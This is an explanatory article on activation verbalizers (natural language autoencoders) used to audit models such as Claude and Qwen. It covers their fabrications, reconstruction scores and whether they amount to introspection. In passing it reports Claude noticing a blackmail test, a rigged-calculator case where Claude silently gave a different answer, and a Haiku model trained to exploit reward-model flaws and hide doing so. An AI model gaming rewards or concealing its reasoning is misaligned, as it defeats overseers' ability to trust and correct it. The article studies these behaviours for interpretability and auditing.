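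In one case, the blackmail test, the researchers could compare the descriptions with what Claude wrote. Claude sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, and the method detected suspicion less often than Claude stated it, partly because it sampled only 50 positions from a long response. But the descriptions showed no suspicion even at positions right next to Claude's written remark, so a thought's absence from the descriptions is only weak evidence that Claude didn't have it.

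Other findings from the audit were easier to confirm. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with a reply left untranslated, and they found such examples.

In another case, Claude had to work out a sum with a calculator tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. Claude reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had already worked out 491 and was relying on it. This matched independent evidence about the unspoken step. An attribution graph, the method that had revealed how Haiku adds, showed that features for "ends in 91" were active while Claude was reading the problem.

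### Descriptions that work without being true

The verbalizer's descriptions also contain fabrications. Its description of the unfinished couplet included a quotation about "wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false statements about the text occurred at a substantial rate and that further training did not make them rarer. Statements about the general theme were right more often than details. The description of a passage about Korean royal records had the right subject but included a source the passage did not mention. A statement was also more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby positions. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and look for independent confirmation.

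Statements about Claude's reasoning are much harder to check than statements about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. The research on false statements did not cover statements about reasoning. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it can identify from an activation that the text is a riddle or a sum and then generate the thoughts that usually go with one.

Accurate reconstruction does not rule out false claims in a description. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a description in which a state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, so the second could be false or missing with little effect on the score. They compare the first part to directions for finding an object and the second to an account of what the object does.

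In the researchers' own measurements, deleting true statements about the text harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But deleting false statements related to the text also did more harm than deleting unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the reconstructor rewards wording that is close to the right activation, whether or not it is true.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much individual statements matter in a publicly released version for Qwen-2.5-7B. For each of 1,517 specific statements, Dingeto changed that statement alone to a false alternative and measured how much the reconstruction worsened:

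drop = score(*z*) − score(*z* with one statement changed)

The descriptions as a whole scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2 per cent of the specific statements. That share is a lower bound, because in a control the test recovered a topic known to be in the activations only 28 per cent of the time. The score stayed high after paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto hid the content words. It therefore seems to reflect the gist of the text, and is of little use for judging whether a particular detail is right.

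Dingeto also built a small artificial setting in which the content of every activation was known exactly. The texts were stories and market scenes made by filling in a template. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed what Dingeto calls private codes, which are false statements that the reconstructor had learned to interpret. For example, if the verbalizer always wrote "mirror" when the story contained a lamp, the reconstructor could learn to produce the activation for a lamp, and training would reward both copies for a false sentence. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor trained separately, dependence on the coded statements fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while dependence on true statements persisted.

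Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in the Claude versions. Rewording the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected the reconstruction, which makes a code based on odd phrasing unlikely. But the test could miss a code made of consistent falsehoods, such as always using "mirror" to stand for something else, because a faithful translation would keep the false meaning. Dingeto's result shows that a false description can still get a high reconstruction score, but the networks were tiny, and nobody has shown that large ones develop such codes.

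### Rewarding the truth

Researchers can add a reward for true statements if reconstruction does not provide one. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had a language model judge the verbalizer's statements during the last 50 rounds of training, rewarding true ones and penalising false ones. This made the statements substantially more accurate, but using the judge throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. The judge could assess only what it could verify from the text, so the reward still did not directly encourage truthful descriptions of the model's reasoning.

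Dingeto changed the original model instead, training it to keep chosen facts in a form that a simple classifier could read. New verbalizers then stated those facts correctly almost every time in the artificial setting. In Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, they did so less than half the time. But a classifier could now read the facts directly from the activations and catch false statements about them. The method works only for facts chosen in advance.

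More training on reconstruction does not reliably improve the descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to answer mathematics problems without writing any working, and checked whether the descriptions of its activations named a plausible technique. The results improved during the first 100 rounds of training and then declined, even though reconstruction kept improving. The standard was also lenient. Haiku's claim that it carried a 1 when adding 36 and 59 would have met it, because carrying is a plausible technique for that sum.

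The researchers also tested whether a description could reveal the cause of a wrong answer. Qwen answered 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right option, then one in which the square marked a wrong option. If Qwen answered the last question wrongly, they removed the square and asked again to see whether the square had caused the error. They then gave a judge only a description of Qwen's activations at the last square and asked whether that square had influenced the answer. Neither longer training nor any change to the method clearly improved on the results reached in the first 100 rounds.

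One possible explanation is that an activation holds little information about what the model would have done without the square. Bazzani and Mossing cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several methods of reading activations, including this one, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. A verbalizer describes a state at one moment, but explaining why a model answered as it did also requires getting the causes right, and those may lie in how the state arose and what later layers did with it.

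### Whether the copy is the model itself

Anthropic describes the basic idea as training Claude "to explain its own activations". "Its own" is arguably literal, because the verbalizer starts with the original model's weights and so already contains layers that respond to the patterns in that model's activations. Li and colleagues' experiments show that such a starting point helps.

A verbalizer copied from the model it describes can also have knowledge that an outsider would lack. Anthropic had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. The model learned about those flaws from invented documents describing a study at Oxford. The researchers made a verbalizer from this model and trained it on ordinary text that never mentioned the study. Its descriptions still referred to the flaws and sometimes named the Oxford study.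 Automated investigators identified the hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the verbalizer and in under 3 per cent without it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the training drew out knowledge already in the model's weights.

Self-knowledge also does not obviously require the same parts to think and to report. If one region of a person's brain monitored another and described it, we would still say the person was introspecting. A model and its verbalizer could be seen as two regions of one larger system.

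This comparison is flawed because a person can use the monitoring region's output, whereas the original Claude never receives the verbalizer's description and would behave the same way if the verbalizer did not exist. Researchers choose an activation and move it from one network to another, perhaps long after the conversation has ended. The second network's weights have also been changed. For this reason, Li and colleagues concede that their trained explainers do not explain themselves in the strictest sense.

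Sharing weights is not essential either. Llama-3-8B described the features of Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B did, and nobody would call one model's description of another introspection. A verbalizer can reveal things that an observer of the model's behaviour would miss, which is how *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines privileged access. It can do this because it is given the activations, and any instrument that reads activations has the same advantage, including the Jacobian lens and a simple classifier.

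The method is useful partly because the two networks are separate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer might report honestly even when the original model would lie, because the verbalizer's reward depends on reconstructing the activation, not on the original's aims. If its reports were Claude's own testimony, a deceptive Claude could be expected to distort them.

A trained copy that reads the original model's activations is therefore best understood as a separate instrument, even though it was made from the same model. Its descriptions depend on the original's internal state, but the original does not produce them. Neither copy simulates the original's thinking, since neither reruns the steps that led to the activation.

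The original model could still get information from the verbalizer. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blog writer's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better when it read the verbalizer's descriptions of its activations than when it read the text. Its activations held information that it could not otherwise use in its answers. But Qwen got that information by reading descriptions that another model could also have read, much as the sleeper in Song and colleagues' example learns of a fever from a thermometer.

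Plunkett and colleagues' models come closer to self-knowledge than verbalizers do, although their reports are much simpler. Apart from some further training, the same network that learned to choose apartments also reported how much ceiling height mattered, and it received no outside readings of its activations. If the same preference produced both the choice and the report, the report was a self-report. To do something similar, a verbalizer would have to be a single network that carried on a conversation and described its own activations as they arose, and its descriptions would have to change when researchers altered those activations.
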